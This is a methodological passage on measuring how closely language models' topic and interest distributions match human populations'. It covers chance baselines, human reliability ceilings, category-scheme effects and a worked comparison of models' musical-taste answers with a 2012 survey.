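That a model and a country share three of their five favourite topics means little unless readers also know how many topics two unrelated lists would share by chance, and how many two samples of people from that country would share. These numbers are the floor and the ceiling for the score, and both depend on the number of categories and the amount of data.

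### What unrelated lists would score

Suppose the category scheme has 16 topics, as in Borah and colleagues' study, and a model picks its top five at random. Each of the people's five favourites has a 5 in 16 chance of being on the model's list, so the lists share 5 × 5/16 = 1.56 topics on average. The probability that they share exactly x topics is

$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{5}{x}\binom{11}{5-x}}{\binom{16}{5}}$$

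The denominator, 4,368, is the number of possible top-five lists. The numerator is the number of lists with x topics from the people's five favourites and the rest from the other 11.

| Shared topics | Number of lists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 462 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 1,650 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 1,650 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 550 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 55 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.02% |

A random list therefore shares three or more topics about 14% of the time (606 of 4,368 possible lists). A researcher who tested seven models that picked at random could expect one of them to match at least three topics out of five, which might look like a decent score. With 11 categories, the average number of shared topics rises to 2.27 and the chance of sharing three or more rises to 39%.

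The rank correlation between two unrelated orderings averages zero, but single results vary widely. With 16 topics, if every order is equally likely, Spearman's rho has a standard deviation of 1/√15, or 0.26, and only 5% of orders give a correlation further from zero than about 0.50. This critical value is higher with fewer topics, at about 0.62 for the 11 categories that MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used and 0.89 for the six topics in the earlier worked example.

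A correlation below the critical value doesn't show that the model and the people differ. If a model's true correlation with a group is 0.50, the correlation measured across 16 categories will fall below the critical value about half the time. When a study tests 18 countries separately, about one can be expected to pass by chance.

The critical values apply only to rank correlations, but a permutation test can give a chance baseline for any score. The researcher keeps the model's shares, shuffles which topic each share belongs to, and computes the score again, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. Six topics have only 720 orders, so the researcher can check them all. The original model in the worked example had an overlap coefficient of 0.60 with the people. Of the 720 orders, 576 score at least that high (p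 = 0.80), and the average is 0.67. Its cosine similarity of 0.75 is also slightly below the average for shuffled data, 0.77. The food-heavy model has the same overlap coefficient of 0.60, but only 48 orders score at least that high (p = 0.07), because a model with 67% of its output on one topic can reach 0.60 only if that topic is the people's favourite.

A permutation test treats all topics as interchangeable, and they often aren't. A broad category such as society and culture may attract many questions from people and a lot of text from models because so much fits into it. The test would count that overlap as shared interest.

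### Why many countries may add little evidence

Averaging over many countries seems to solve the problem of having few topics. Across Borah and colleagues' 18 countries, the average Spearman correlation was 0.17 for LLaMA-3-8B, the only one of the six models with a positive result. If the countries were 18 independent tests, this average would have a standard error of 0.26/√18 = 0.06 and would be nearly three standard errors above zero.

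They are not independent if the model gives almost the same list for every country and the countries' own rankings also resemble each other. In that case the researcher is making much the same comparison 18 times. For C countries, the equivalent number of independent tests is

$$C_{\text{eff}}=\frac{C}{1+(C-1)\,r\,s}$$

where r is the average correlation between the human rankings of different countries and s is the average correlation between the model's lists. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.9, which are invented but plausible values, 18 countries are worth only about two. The standard error is then 0.18, larger than the result itself. If either correlation were zero, all 18 countries would count in full.

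In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), language models matched survey ratings from 90 societies mostly by reproducing views that people hold nearly everywhere. Respondents rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were, and GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. Within a society, the estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. When societies were compared on one scenario at a time, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, so the high correlations within societies are weak evidence that the models can predict how societies differ.

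Researchers studying interests can run the same check by testing whether a model ranks sport higher for the countries where people rank it higher. They can also shuffle the countries instead of the topics, for example by comparing the model's list for Brazil with the human data for Japan. If the average score barely falls, the model's lists contain little information about particular countries.

Neighbouring countries share languages and history, so they are not independent data points. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models recover a society's distinctive norms better when its people see its norms as strict. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ordinary p-value was 0.006. Shuffling societies only within their own region raised it to 0.19, so the association may reflect little more than differences between regions.

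### What a second sample of people would score

Two surveys of the same population rarely agree perfectly, so we shouldn't expect a model to match either one perfectly. Researchers usually measure this human ceiling by randomly splitting the respondents into two halves, computing the result in each half, and correlating the two. They repeat the split many times because the correlation from any single split may be unusually high by chance.

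Before the 2026 survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county began, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions. They ranked the questions by average predicted answer, by how much the predicted answers varied, and by how far apart different groups were predicted to be. They then compared these rankings with those from 1,161 real respondents.

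| Questions ranked by | One half of the people against the other | GPT-4.1 against one half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

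The model scored higher for average answers (0.71) than for employment (0.51), but its score for average answers was much further below the human ceiling. The employment ranking is unreliable partly because only 51 respondents were unemployed. For ideology, the ceiling is so low that even an excellent model would have scored low.

Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so these ceilings are too low for a comparison with the full survey. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation between two full-sized samples, R, from the correlation between two halves, r:

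$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

For employment, 0.55 becomes 0.71. This is the reliability of the human data, R, but a perfect model could exceed it. Two surveys both contain sampling error, while a model that matched the population's true values would contain none, so its expected correlation with the survey is √R, or 0.84 here. Studies often confuse the two figures. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and models understand abstract concepts, describes the correlation between two panels, which is R, as the highest expected for a noiseless model, but the correct figure is √R.

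Models are noisy too, since the same prompt can produce different topics on different runs. Noise on both sides lowers the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_H R_M}$$

R_H is the reliability of the human data, and R_M is the reliability of the model's data. A researcher can estimate R_M by correlating separate runs of the model. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that judge images, trained ten copies of each network and averaged the correlations between all 45 pairs.

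### Fifty answers in sixteen categories

Human data for a single country can be sparse, as Borah and colleagues acknowledge about the Yahoo! Answers archive. Suppose 50 people each name their favourite of 16 topics, and the true shares in the population are 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1%. Each topic gets about three answers on average. Some topics must tie, because 16 different counts would add up to at least 120 and there are only 50 answers. A topic with a true share of 8% will get more answers than the most popular topic, which has 12%, about one time in five.

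The reliability of the shares can be worked out from the true spread between topics and the expected sampling error:

$$R_H\approx\frac{\sum p_i^2-\frac1n}{\sum p_i^2-\frac1n+\frac{1-\sum p_i^2}{N}}$$

Here p is a topic's true share, n is the number of topics and N is the number of answers. The squared shares add up to 0.0784, so the spread between topics is 0.0784 − 0.0625 = 0.0159. The sampling error is larger, at 0.9216/50 = 0.0184. Reliability is therefore 0.46, so more than half of the variation in the survey is noise. The last column below shows the effect on a model whose true correlation with the population is 0.60 and whose own reliability is 0.90.

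| Answers | Second sample of people (R) | Perfect model (√R) | Model with a true correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

These figures are for Pearson correlations between shares, and rank correlations behave similarly. With 50 answers, the expected correlation is 0.39, below the critical value of about 0.50, so a researcher would probably report no match. With 500 answers, the same model would be more likely than not to pass.

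Other scores have human ceilings too. Two samples of 50 people from this population would have an overlap coefficient of only about 0.7. For this reason, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) applies each of its measures to two separate groups of real respondents. If only the shares and the sample size are available, researchers can simulate two surveys from them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which compares a model's internal representation of demographic groups with survey data, used this method and found human reliabilities of at least 0.985. The model's reliabilities were 0.72 to 0.94, so most of the noise came from the model.

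Dividing an observed correlation by √(R_H R_M) estimates what it would be without noise. When Eriksson and colleagues did this for their comparison across societies, the correlations rose only from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40, so noise was not the main reason for the weak results. The correction can't fix a biased sample, and when reliability is low it magnifies any error in the original correlation.

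The bootstrap shows how uncertain a score is. A researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the scores form an interval. When Bafna and colleagues resampled their 22 questions, the interval around the correlation of 0.71 for average answers ran from 0.34 to 0.90.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty in whatever the researcher resamples. *The Grounding Gap* resamples ten runs of each model, so its error margins leave out uncertainty in the human data. For a survey of interests, researchers usually need to resample the respondents. Resampling respondents still has a weakness when there are only 50 answers, because a topic that nobody happened to name stays at zero in every resampled dataset.

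### Predicting one person better than another person does

Some studies compare the model with a single person instead of a second sample. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of invented life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories varied in details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, and GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The human results were not yet public, so the model could not have memorised them.

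Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36). Its choices therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

This is a real result about prediction, but Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that it doesn't mean the model knows people better than they know themselves. People are inconsistent, making the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later (a correlation of 0.49). In the study's statistical model, people answer as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 6% with it.

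People also disagree with each other, which gives an advantage to any model that picks the popular answer. The study estimates that, after removing noise, 80% of people prefer the same life in an average pair. With the noise, 71% choose it. A model that always chooses that life agrees with a random person 71% of the time. Two random people agree when both choose that life or both choose the other, which happens 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time. For any majority share p, the model's advantage over a random person is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative.

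So the benchmark of 0.22 is fairly easy to beat. All eight model settings in the study exceeded it, including GPT-4o mini at 0.26, although the study estimates that GPT-4o mini identified the majority preference only 70% of the time. A poll would be a harder benchmark than a single person. Under the study's own model, the majority choice of a very large crowd would correlate with one person's choice at about 0.41, which is higher than either GPT-5.4 result.

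Telling GPT-5.4 about the respondent made little difference, though it might have helped the model predict the minority's choices. When the model had the person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight attitude questions, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with reasoning. The details changed many of the model's choices without making them more accurate overall.

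A model that always gives the majority answer would imitate a group's interests poorly. If 71% of people prefer reading about sport and 29% prefer gardening, sport is the best single guess for each reader, but a model that writes only about sport ignores the interests of the other 29%. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar contrast in their data on norms. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than 82% of that society's respondents were, the best result of the four models, yet it had the lowest correlation across societies.

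Simulated respondents often lack variety. In Bafna and colleagues' study, every simulated resident said they never cycled, and 85% said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. The distribution of simulated answers differed detectably from the human one for 20 of the 22 questions, even though the model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well.

Researchers can restore some of the variety by changing how they ask. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked GPT-4o mini each of 84 policy questions 20 times for each of 20 demographic groups. The standard deviation of its answers was on average 0.42 lower than that of real people when it answered as one member of a group at a time, and 0.04 higher when it estimated the group's whole distribution at once.

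## How the choice of categories changes the score

Every score described so far starts from a fixed list of topics chosen by a researcher, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose two researchers have the six-topic data from the earlier worked example, in which the people favour food and music and the model favours film and health. Both decide that six topics are too many for their sample and merge them into three pairs.

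| Scheme | Merged category | Human share | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Food and health | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| First | Music and film | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| First | Biology and physics | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | Food and music | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Second | Film and health | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Second | Biology and physics | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first researcher finds a perfect match. The second finds a model whose order of preference is closer to the reverse of the people's.

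| Scheme | Spearman | Overlap coefficient | Average overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six topics | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| First merged scheme | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Second merged scheme | −0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last column is the chance baseline, the average over every possible order of the model's shares. In the second scheme the overlap coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.69, but 0.69 only equals the chance baseline. The perfect Spearman correlation in the first scheme is also weak evidence, because one of the six possible orders of three categories gives a correlation of 1.

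The first scheme hides every difference between the people and the model, yet hardly anyone would object to it, because its pairs fit under the headings "lifestyle", "entertainment" and "science". A reviewer would probably query the second, since film and health make an odd pair. There are 15 ways to divide six topics into three pairs. Four of them give a Spearman correlation of 1, four give −1, and the other seven fall in between. With 16 topics there are about two million ways to make eight pairs, so a researcher who tried a few sensible-looking schemes and kept the best could report almost any correlation.

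### Merging never lowers the overlap coefficient

In all 15 pairings, the overlap coefficient is at least 0.69, well above the original 0.60. This is no accident of the example. Take any two categories with human shares h₁ and h₂ and model shares m₁ and m₂. Then

$$\min(h_1,m_1)+\min(h_2,m_2)\;\le\;\min(h_1+h_2,\;m_1+m_2)$$

Each minimum on the left is no larger than the human share in it, so the left side is at most h₁ + h₂. By the same argument, it is at most m₁ + m₂. It therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two sums, which is the right side. The left side is the two categories' contribution to the overlap coefficient before the merger, and the right side is their contribution afterwards. The other categories' contributions don't change. Any coarser scheme results from a series of such mergers, so the rule covers every coarser scheme.

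How much the overlap rises depends on which errors cancel. The model writes 0.15 too little about food and 0.15 too much about health, so merging those two topics removes both errors and adds 0.15 to the overlap. It writes too little about both food and music, so merging those two adds nothing. In the second scheme, the whole rise of 0.09 comes from merging biology and physics, the only topics whose errors cancel.

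An overlap coefficient means little unless the reader knows how fine the categories are. A scheme with a single category gives every model an overlap of 1, and a scheme so fine that no human text shares a category with a model text gives every model 0. A study with 10 categories that reports 0.80 therefore hasn't necessarily found a closer match than a study with 50 categories that reports 0.60.

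Merging categories can never raise Jensen–Shannon divergence, just as it can never lower the overlap coefficient. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a topic reveals about its source, and hearing only "food or health" can't reveal more than hearing which of the two it was. The general principle is called the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states it for a family of measures called f-divergences: transforming the data can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to this family, and so does total variation distance, as *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) notes. Since the overlap coefficient is 1 minus total variation distance, the result proved above is a special case.

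For Jensen–Shannon divergence, the loss can also be measured exactly:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{fine}}=\mathrm{JSD}_{\text{coarse}}+\text{information lost within the merged categories}$$

The divergence across the six topics is 0.130. It falls to zero under the first scheme and to 0.094 under the second, which leaves out the 0.036 that comes from differences between topics in the same pair.

### Rank correlation has no such rule

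Merging categories can change a rank correlation because the correlation depends on the order of the categories, and the merged category may rank differently from its parts. Suppose people give sport 0.40 of their attention, baking 0.31 and gardening 0.29, while a model gives them 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. The orders are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1. If baking and gardening are merged into "home", people give home 0.60 and sport 0.40, while the model gives home 0.20 and sport 0.80. The correlation is then −1, but the overlap coefficient is 0.60 both before and after the merger.

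Cosine similarity can also move in either direction when the categories change. It falls from 0.80 to 0.74 in this example but rises under both mergers of the six topics. The overlap between lists of favourites is just as unpredictable. If a researcher splits food into home cooking and restaurants, with 0.14 and 0.13 of the people's interest, neither half makes the people's top three, and health takes food's place. Health is also in the model's top three, so the overlap rises from 1 to 2 although nobody's preferences have changed.

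### Broad categories, leftovers and giants

Splitting food had this effect because a category's rank depends on its breadth as well as on how much people like what is in it. The categories in everyday schemes vary widely in breadth. *Specialisation and/or Convergence* (Kaitila, 2013) studied European exports using a customs scheme in which the code for machinery and boilers covers 551 product groups and five others cover fewer than ten each. Topic lists are also uneven, since they can include both "sport", which covers hundreds of activities, and "chess", which is a single activity.

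When some categories are broader than others, people's topic shares can correlate with a model's even if their preferences are unrelated. This happens because each share reflects both the category's breadth and the strength of preference for what is in it, multiplied together, and the breadth is the same for people and the model. If breadth varies across categories as much as preferences do on a logarithmic scale, it accounts for half of the variation in each side's log shares. The log shares would then correlate at about 0.50 even with unrelated preferences, which is roughly the critical value for 16 topics. A permutation test would not reveal that breadth caused the correlation.

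One way to correct for breadth is to divide each category's share by its share of a neutral collection of text, so that the score compares departures from what breadth alone would predict. But a neutral collection is hard to find. An encyclopaedia has many articles on football partly because the subject is broad and partly because people love it, so dividing by the number of articles removes some of the interest along with the breadth.

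An "other" category merges all the topics that the scheme doesn't name. Suppose the six topics make up only 70% of each side's texts and the rest go to "other". If the overlap within the six topics is still 0.60, the overall coefficient is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.72. But if the people's "other" texts are about fishing and knitting, and the model's are about typography and the nature of memory, those texts don't overlap and the true figure is 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. A study can report 0.42 and 0.72 as lower and upper limits, and a wide gap between them is a sign that the scheme needs more categories.

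A single very large category causes a similar problem. If it makes up 60% of both the people's topics and the model's, their overlap can't fall below 0.60, however the other 40% is distributed. Architecture dominated the Pearson correlations across 11 cultural facets in this way. It helps to compute the score again without the large category, to check agreement on everything else, and once more with that category divided into parts, to check agreement inside it.

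### Who drew up the list, and who did the sorting

Researchers often take the categories from one side's data, usually the human side, because a survey or website already has a list. That list makes fine distinctions where people have many interests and coarse ones elsewhere. A general-interest survey might put programming and mathematics under one heading, "science and technology", and the score would then miss any difference between the people and the model within that heading.

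Deriving separate categories from the people's text and the model's text creates another difficulty. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) compared 173 students' impressions of five US cities with those Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote when prompted to imagine being a college student. They fitted one topic model to the students' answers and another to Gemini's. Topic models are statistical methods that find groups of words that tend to occur together. Each model had nine topics, and the researchers chose nine for Gemini partly to match the students' model.

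France and Albinsson report "high concordance" between the students' topics and Gemini's, and both sets include Hollywood, drinking and parties. But casinos appear in the names of two student topics and have no topic of their own in Gemini's set, which includes one topic for hot chicken and another for bachelorette parties. The two sets of nine topics don't share common categories, so researchers can't compute an overlap coefficient, and the finding of concordance is based on reading two lists of words. Fitting one topic model to an equal mixture of student and Gemini answers would give comparable shares, although the topics would still depend on the mixture.

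Many texts also belong in more than one category. For example, half of a group's posts might be about healthy cooking and half about film, and a model might write exactly the same texts. If the people who posted filed their cooking posts under health, but a labeller files the model's cooking texts under food, the overlap coefficient is 0.50 even though the texts are identical. Counting each cooking text as half food and half health would raise it to 1 if researchers do this for both sets. If they split only the model's texts, the overlap is 0.75.

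The score can also depend on who does the labelling. Users or survey staff often labelled the human data years ago, while a language model labels the new outputs. Labellers can differ a great deal. In *LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (2026), one model scored 24% for agreement with a tax service's experts, and a fine-tuned one scored 67%.

Using the same labeller for model and human texts is better than using two, but it can overstate the overlap. The data-processing inequality also covers random errors, so a labeller that makes the same kinds of mistake on both sets of texts can bring the two distributions closer together but can't move them further apart. If it assigns a quarter of all texts to a category at random, every gap between the shares shrinks by a quarter, and a true overlap of 0.60 becomes 0.70. With two different labellers, the measured overlap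 can be too high or too low.

Even a single labeller may treat human and model texts inconsistently, because people and models write differently. Much of the variety in Gemini's answers came from invented compounds such as "walletemptying" and "gumboscented", whereas the students said that a city was expensive or smelled of food without using such words. A labeller that handles plain English well could still misclassify these compounds. A simple check is to have the labeller used for the model's texts relabel a sample of the human texts, and to compute the overlap between the old and new labels. If that overlap is only 0.80, a model's score of 0.75 is about as high as could be expected.

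### The same problem on maps

Geographers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They call it the modifiable areal unit problem, because people could have drawn the borders of counties and districts elsewhere. According to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004), Gehlke and Biehl noticed parts of it in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979 after testing how correlations varied under different boundaries.

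UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry from a US consortium for geographic information science, distinguishes two ways maps can differ. Two maps differ in scale if the units of one nest inside the units of the other, as counties nest inside states. They differ in zoning if they have the same number of units but different borders. Going from six topics to three changes the scale, while the two researchers with three categories each disagree because their zoning differs.

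In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) correlated population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 US presidential vote within each state, using cities and towns, counties, school districts, legislative districts and Congressional districts in turn. Denser places generally voted more Democratic, but the strength of the relationship varied widely with the unit. For Congressional districts, it ranged from an almost perfect positive correlation in Minnesota to an almost perfect negative one in Idaho, which has only two districts, and two points always lie on a straight line. A correlation over three or four broad topics can also look strong simply because there are so few points.

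Their simulations are stronger evidence. They scattered artificial data over a grid of 100 by 100 cells, grouped the cells into blocks of 4 to 100 cells, and then shifted the blocks one cell east or south. In one dataset, two variables had a statistically significant negative association across single cells but a significant positive one under most groupings. Changing the grouping altered whether a result was significant in about a third of comparisons in one setting, and in more than a tenth even in the most stable setting.

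Researchers can group topics more freely than mapmakers can group areas. Mapmakers normally join only areas that touch, but a researcher can join any two topics, such as film and health. A researcher who uses the overlap coefficient does at least know whether a merger will push the score up or down. Merging areas on a map has no such predictable effect on correlations, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) endorse Openshaw's 1984 remark that this problem is among the most important still unresolved in spatial analysis.

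### Choosing a scheme and sticking to it

A common response to the problem is to repeat the analysis with a second set of units. Lee and colleagues think it is better to show from theory why one set of units is right for the question. For example, a theory about city governments should be tested with data for cities. They recommend repeating the analysis only where several sets of units remain plausible, and they point out that the repetition is more convincing when the list of plausible alternatives is short, since agreement between two schemes out of two million is weak evidence.

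The intended use can determine the choice of topic categories. A company that wants to offer users eight buttons with suggested subjects already has its categories, so it doesn't need to know how the score would change with 50. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), a study of methods for finding topics, used 320 topics because one intended application, competitive intelligence, needs fine distinctions. It also compared quality at 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 topics.

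A category scheme is harder to choose without a use in mind, and asking people which one looks best may not settle it. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), expert annotators judged topics from models with different numbers of topics, but their judgements were not enough to support strong conclusions about which number was better.

The finest categories available are not always the best choice, even if readers can merge them later. Lee and colleagues warn that smaller geographic units are not automatically more valid, since they introduce artificial variation and are more exposed to errors about where people are. Finer topic categories cause a similar problem in a small survey. Fifty answers spread over 16 categories are already more than half noise, and spreading them over 60 would add much more.

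Researchers should write down the categories, the rule for texts with several topics and the instructions to the labeller before they see any scores. The scheme may still be wrong, but this prevents them from trying alternatives among the two million pairings without reporting it.

### Reporting several levels

Where the data allow it, a study can publish the score at two or three nested levels of categories. Each level should have its own chance baseline and human ceiling, because both change when categories merge. For the overlap coefficient, the difference between levels shows how much of the mismatch lies within the broader categories. In the six-topic example, 40% of the model's output would have to change topic to match people's interests. Under the first scheme, all of that change would happen within broad categories, so the output matches people's general interests but not their specific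 ones. Under the second scheme, 31 of the 40 percentage points would have to move from one broad category to another.

Trade economists measure the similarity of countries' exports with an index that is the same as the overlap coefficient, so their work offers some evidence of how much the level of detail matters in practice. They also tend to state the level. A Federal Reserve (2025) table of trade data, for instance, is labelled as using three-digit product codes. Kaitila compared each of 27 EU countries with the euro area as a whole in 2012, first with 97 product groups and then with 7,396. The countries' scores at the two levels had a correlation of 0.92, so countries that resembled the euro area in broad terms mostly resembled it in detail too.

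This is fairly reassuring for studies that rank several models against the same people, since the ranking may hold when the categories become broader or narrower, even though every score changes. But this is only one dataset, and customs officials have refined their product codes with far more care than most topic lists receive. Another measure in the same study was less stable. Between 1999 and 2012, the exports of the 15 older EU members became less concentrated across the 97 broad groups but more concentrated across the 7,396 narrow ones. A researcher who used only one level would have had no reason to suspect the opposite trend at the other.

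### Distances that know which topics are close

Reporting the score at each level still treats every category as equally far from all the others at that level. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the species found at different sites. PRIMER-e's *Aggregation*, the manual for the ecological software PRIMER, describes two solutions they use: adding up species counts into broader groups such as genera, and using measures of resemblance that account for how closely the species are related.

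The earth mover's distance applies the second solution to topics. It is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, of each share moved multiplied by the distance it travels. If every pair of topics is 1 apart, this total is the total variation distance, and 1 minus it is the ordinary overlap coefficient. A hierarchical version uses shorter distances within a broad category, for example 0.5 within a category and 1 between categories. Under the first merged scheme, the whole 0.40 then moves within broad categories, so the total is 0.20 and the score is 0.80. Under the second, 0.09 moves within broad categories and 0.31 moves between them, so the total is 0.355 and the score is about 0.65.

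Each of these scores is the average of the overlap coefficients for six topics and for three, which are 0.60 and 1.00 for the first score and 0.60 and 0.69 for the second. With a two-level tree, the hierarchical distance is therefore another way of combining the levels, and the distance assigned to a short move sets their weights. Using it means assuming that the tree and the assigned distances are right, and the two researchers still get different answers for the same reason as before.

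An embedding-based distance does not use the tree. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers can measure the distance between two topics, or between individual texts with no categories at all, and use it as the length of a move. This removes the borders between categories but assumes that topics or texts with similar embeddings also attract similar interest, although they can be similar in other ways.

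*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) distinguishes taxonomic similarity (a guitar and a cello) from thematic relatedness (a guitar and a concert). Across 17 topic models and nine collections of text, the balance between the two was stable for each type of model and helped predict which tasks a model would do well. A distance based on similarity would place a language model that writes about rugby close to a group of football fans, while a distance based on relatedness would place a model that writes about stadiums and transfer fees closer. Relatedness seems nearer to what football fans care about, but a study that relies on this assumption should test it by asking fans.

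## Comparisons with surveys of taste, importance and vocational interest

Categories cause less trouble when a survey has a fixed list of them and the model answers the same questions as people did. Ma and colleagues' study of musical taste comes closest to this, because people and models both answered yes or no for the same 17 genres and nobody had to sort any text.

### Musical taste

Each persona prompt set the date as 2012, the year of the survey, and described one of the 9,249 respondents. The model answered for all 17 genres in one reply. GPT-4.1 gave 30 replies per respondent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 gave 15 each, for a total of 554,940. Newer models have since replaced all three. The table shows the percentage who said they liked each genre.

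| Genre | People | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Country | 44 | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Pop | 37 | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Blues | 31 | 74 | 92 | 58 |
| Classical | 28 | 56 | 54 | 47 |
| Jazz | 28 | 65 | 57 | 32 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Broadway | 22 | 42 | 51 | 35 |
| Alternative rock | 20 | 18 | 23 | 24 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
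| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Bluegrass | 19 | 71 | 64 | 60 |
| Latin | 18 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Electronic | 15 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Asian, African or Middle Eastern | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The most striking error is for folk, which about 19% of the people liked, compared with 82% of GPT-4.1's silicon sample. Most of this table would be useless to a market researcher who needed the percentages.

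The models' order of the genres is much closer to the survey's. The Spearman correlation with the survey is 0.75 for GPT-4.1, 0.78 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 17 genres, only 5% of random orders give a correlation further from zero than about 0.49, so all three results are well above what chance would usually produce. Each model also shares three of its top five genres with the survey respondents (classic rock, country and blues), but this is weaker evidence, since a random list would share at least three about 12% of the time. Without folk and bluegrass, GPT-4.1's correlation would be 0.90.

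GPT-4.1 does less well on a score based on shares. If each genre's percentage is divided by the total for all 17, the survey and the silicon sample become distributions of likes with an overlap coefficient of 0.81. GPT-4.1 puts the genres in roughly the right order, but it exaggerates the differences between them so much that a sample that liked every genre equally would score slightly higher, at 0.82.

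### Which genres the models over-like

The average respondent liked 4.1 of the 17 genres. In the silicon samples, the average was 7.8 for both GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and 6.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ma and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them say yes too often. That would explain an excess of likes across all genres, but GPT-4.1 overestimates ten genres by an average of 40 percentage points and underestimates the other seven by an average of 4. All three models underestimate Latin music, reggae, and Asian, African or Middle Eastern music.

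According to Ma and colleagues, the models overestimate liking most for unpopular genres. This conclusion needs care because the study counts a genre as popular only if it appeared in the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, between 2005 and early 2012. Classic rock is therefore classed as unpopular, although more people liked it than any other genre. Blues is classed as popular, yet DeepSeek R1 overestimates liking for it by 61 points.

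One of the published averages is also wrong or follows an unstated rule. The study reports that people liked the unpopular genres 26.5% of the time, but its nine rows for those genres average 24.5%. Calculated from the rows, which are the safer basis, GPT-4.1's average overestimate is 33 points for the unpopular genres and 9 points for the popular ones, so the difference remains. But the most overestimated genres seem to share age more than obscurity, since gospel, folk, bluegrass, blues and country are all old American styles.

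### Do the right tastes go together?

A silicon sample could have the right percentage for every genre and still combine genres in ways that real listeners don't. To test this, Ma and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no answers are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On average, the association between two genres is almost as strong in the silicon samples (0.25) as in the survey (0.26). But the strength of a pair's association in the survey barely predicts its strength in the silicon samples, with a correlation of only 0.06 across the 136 pairs of genres.

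Ma and colleagues correctly call the two sets essentially uncorrelated, but they report a p-value below 0.01, whereas a correlation of 0.06 across 136 pairs has a p-value of about 0.5. Noise in the human data does not explain the low correlation, because a survey of 9,249 people measures each association with a standard error of only about 0.01.

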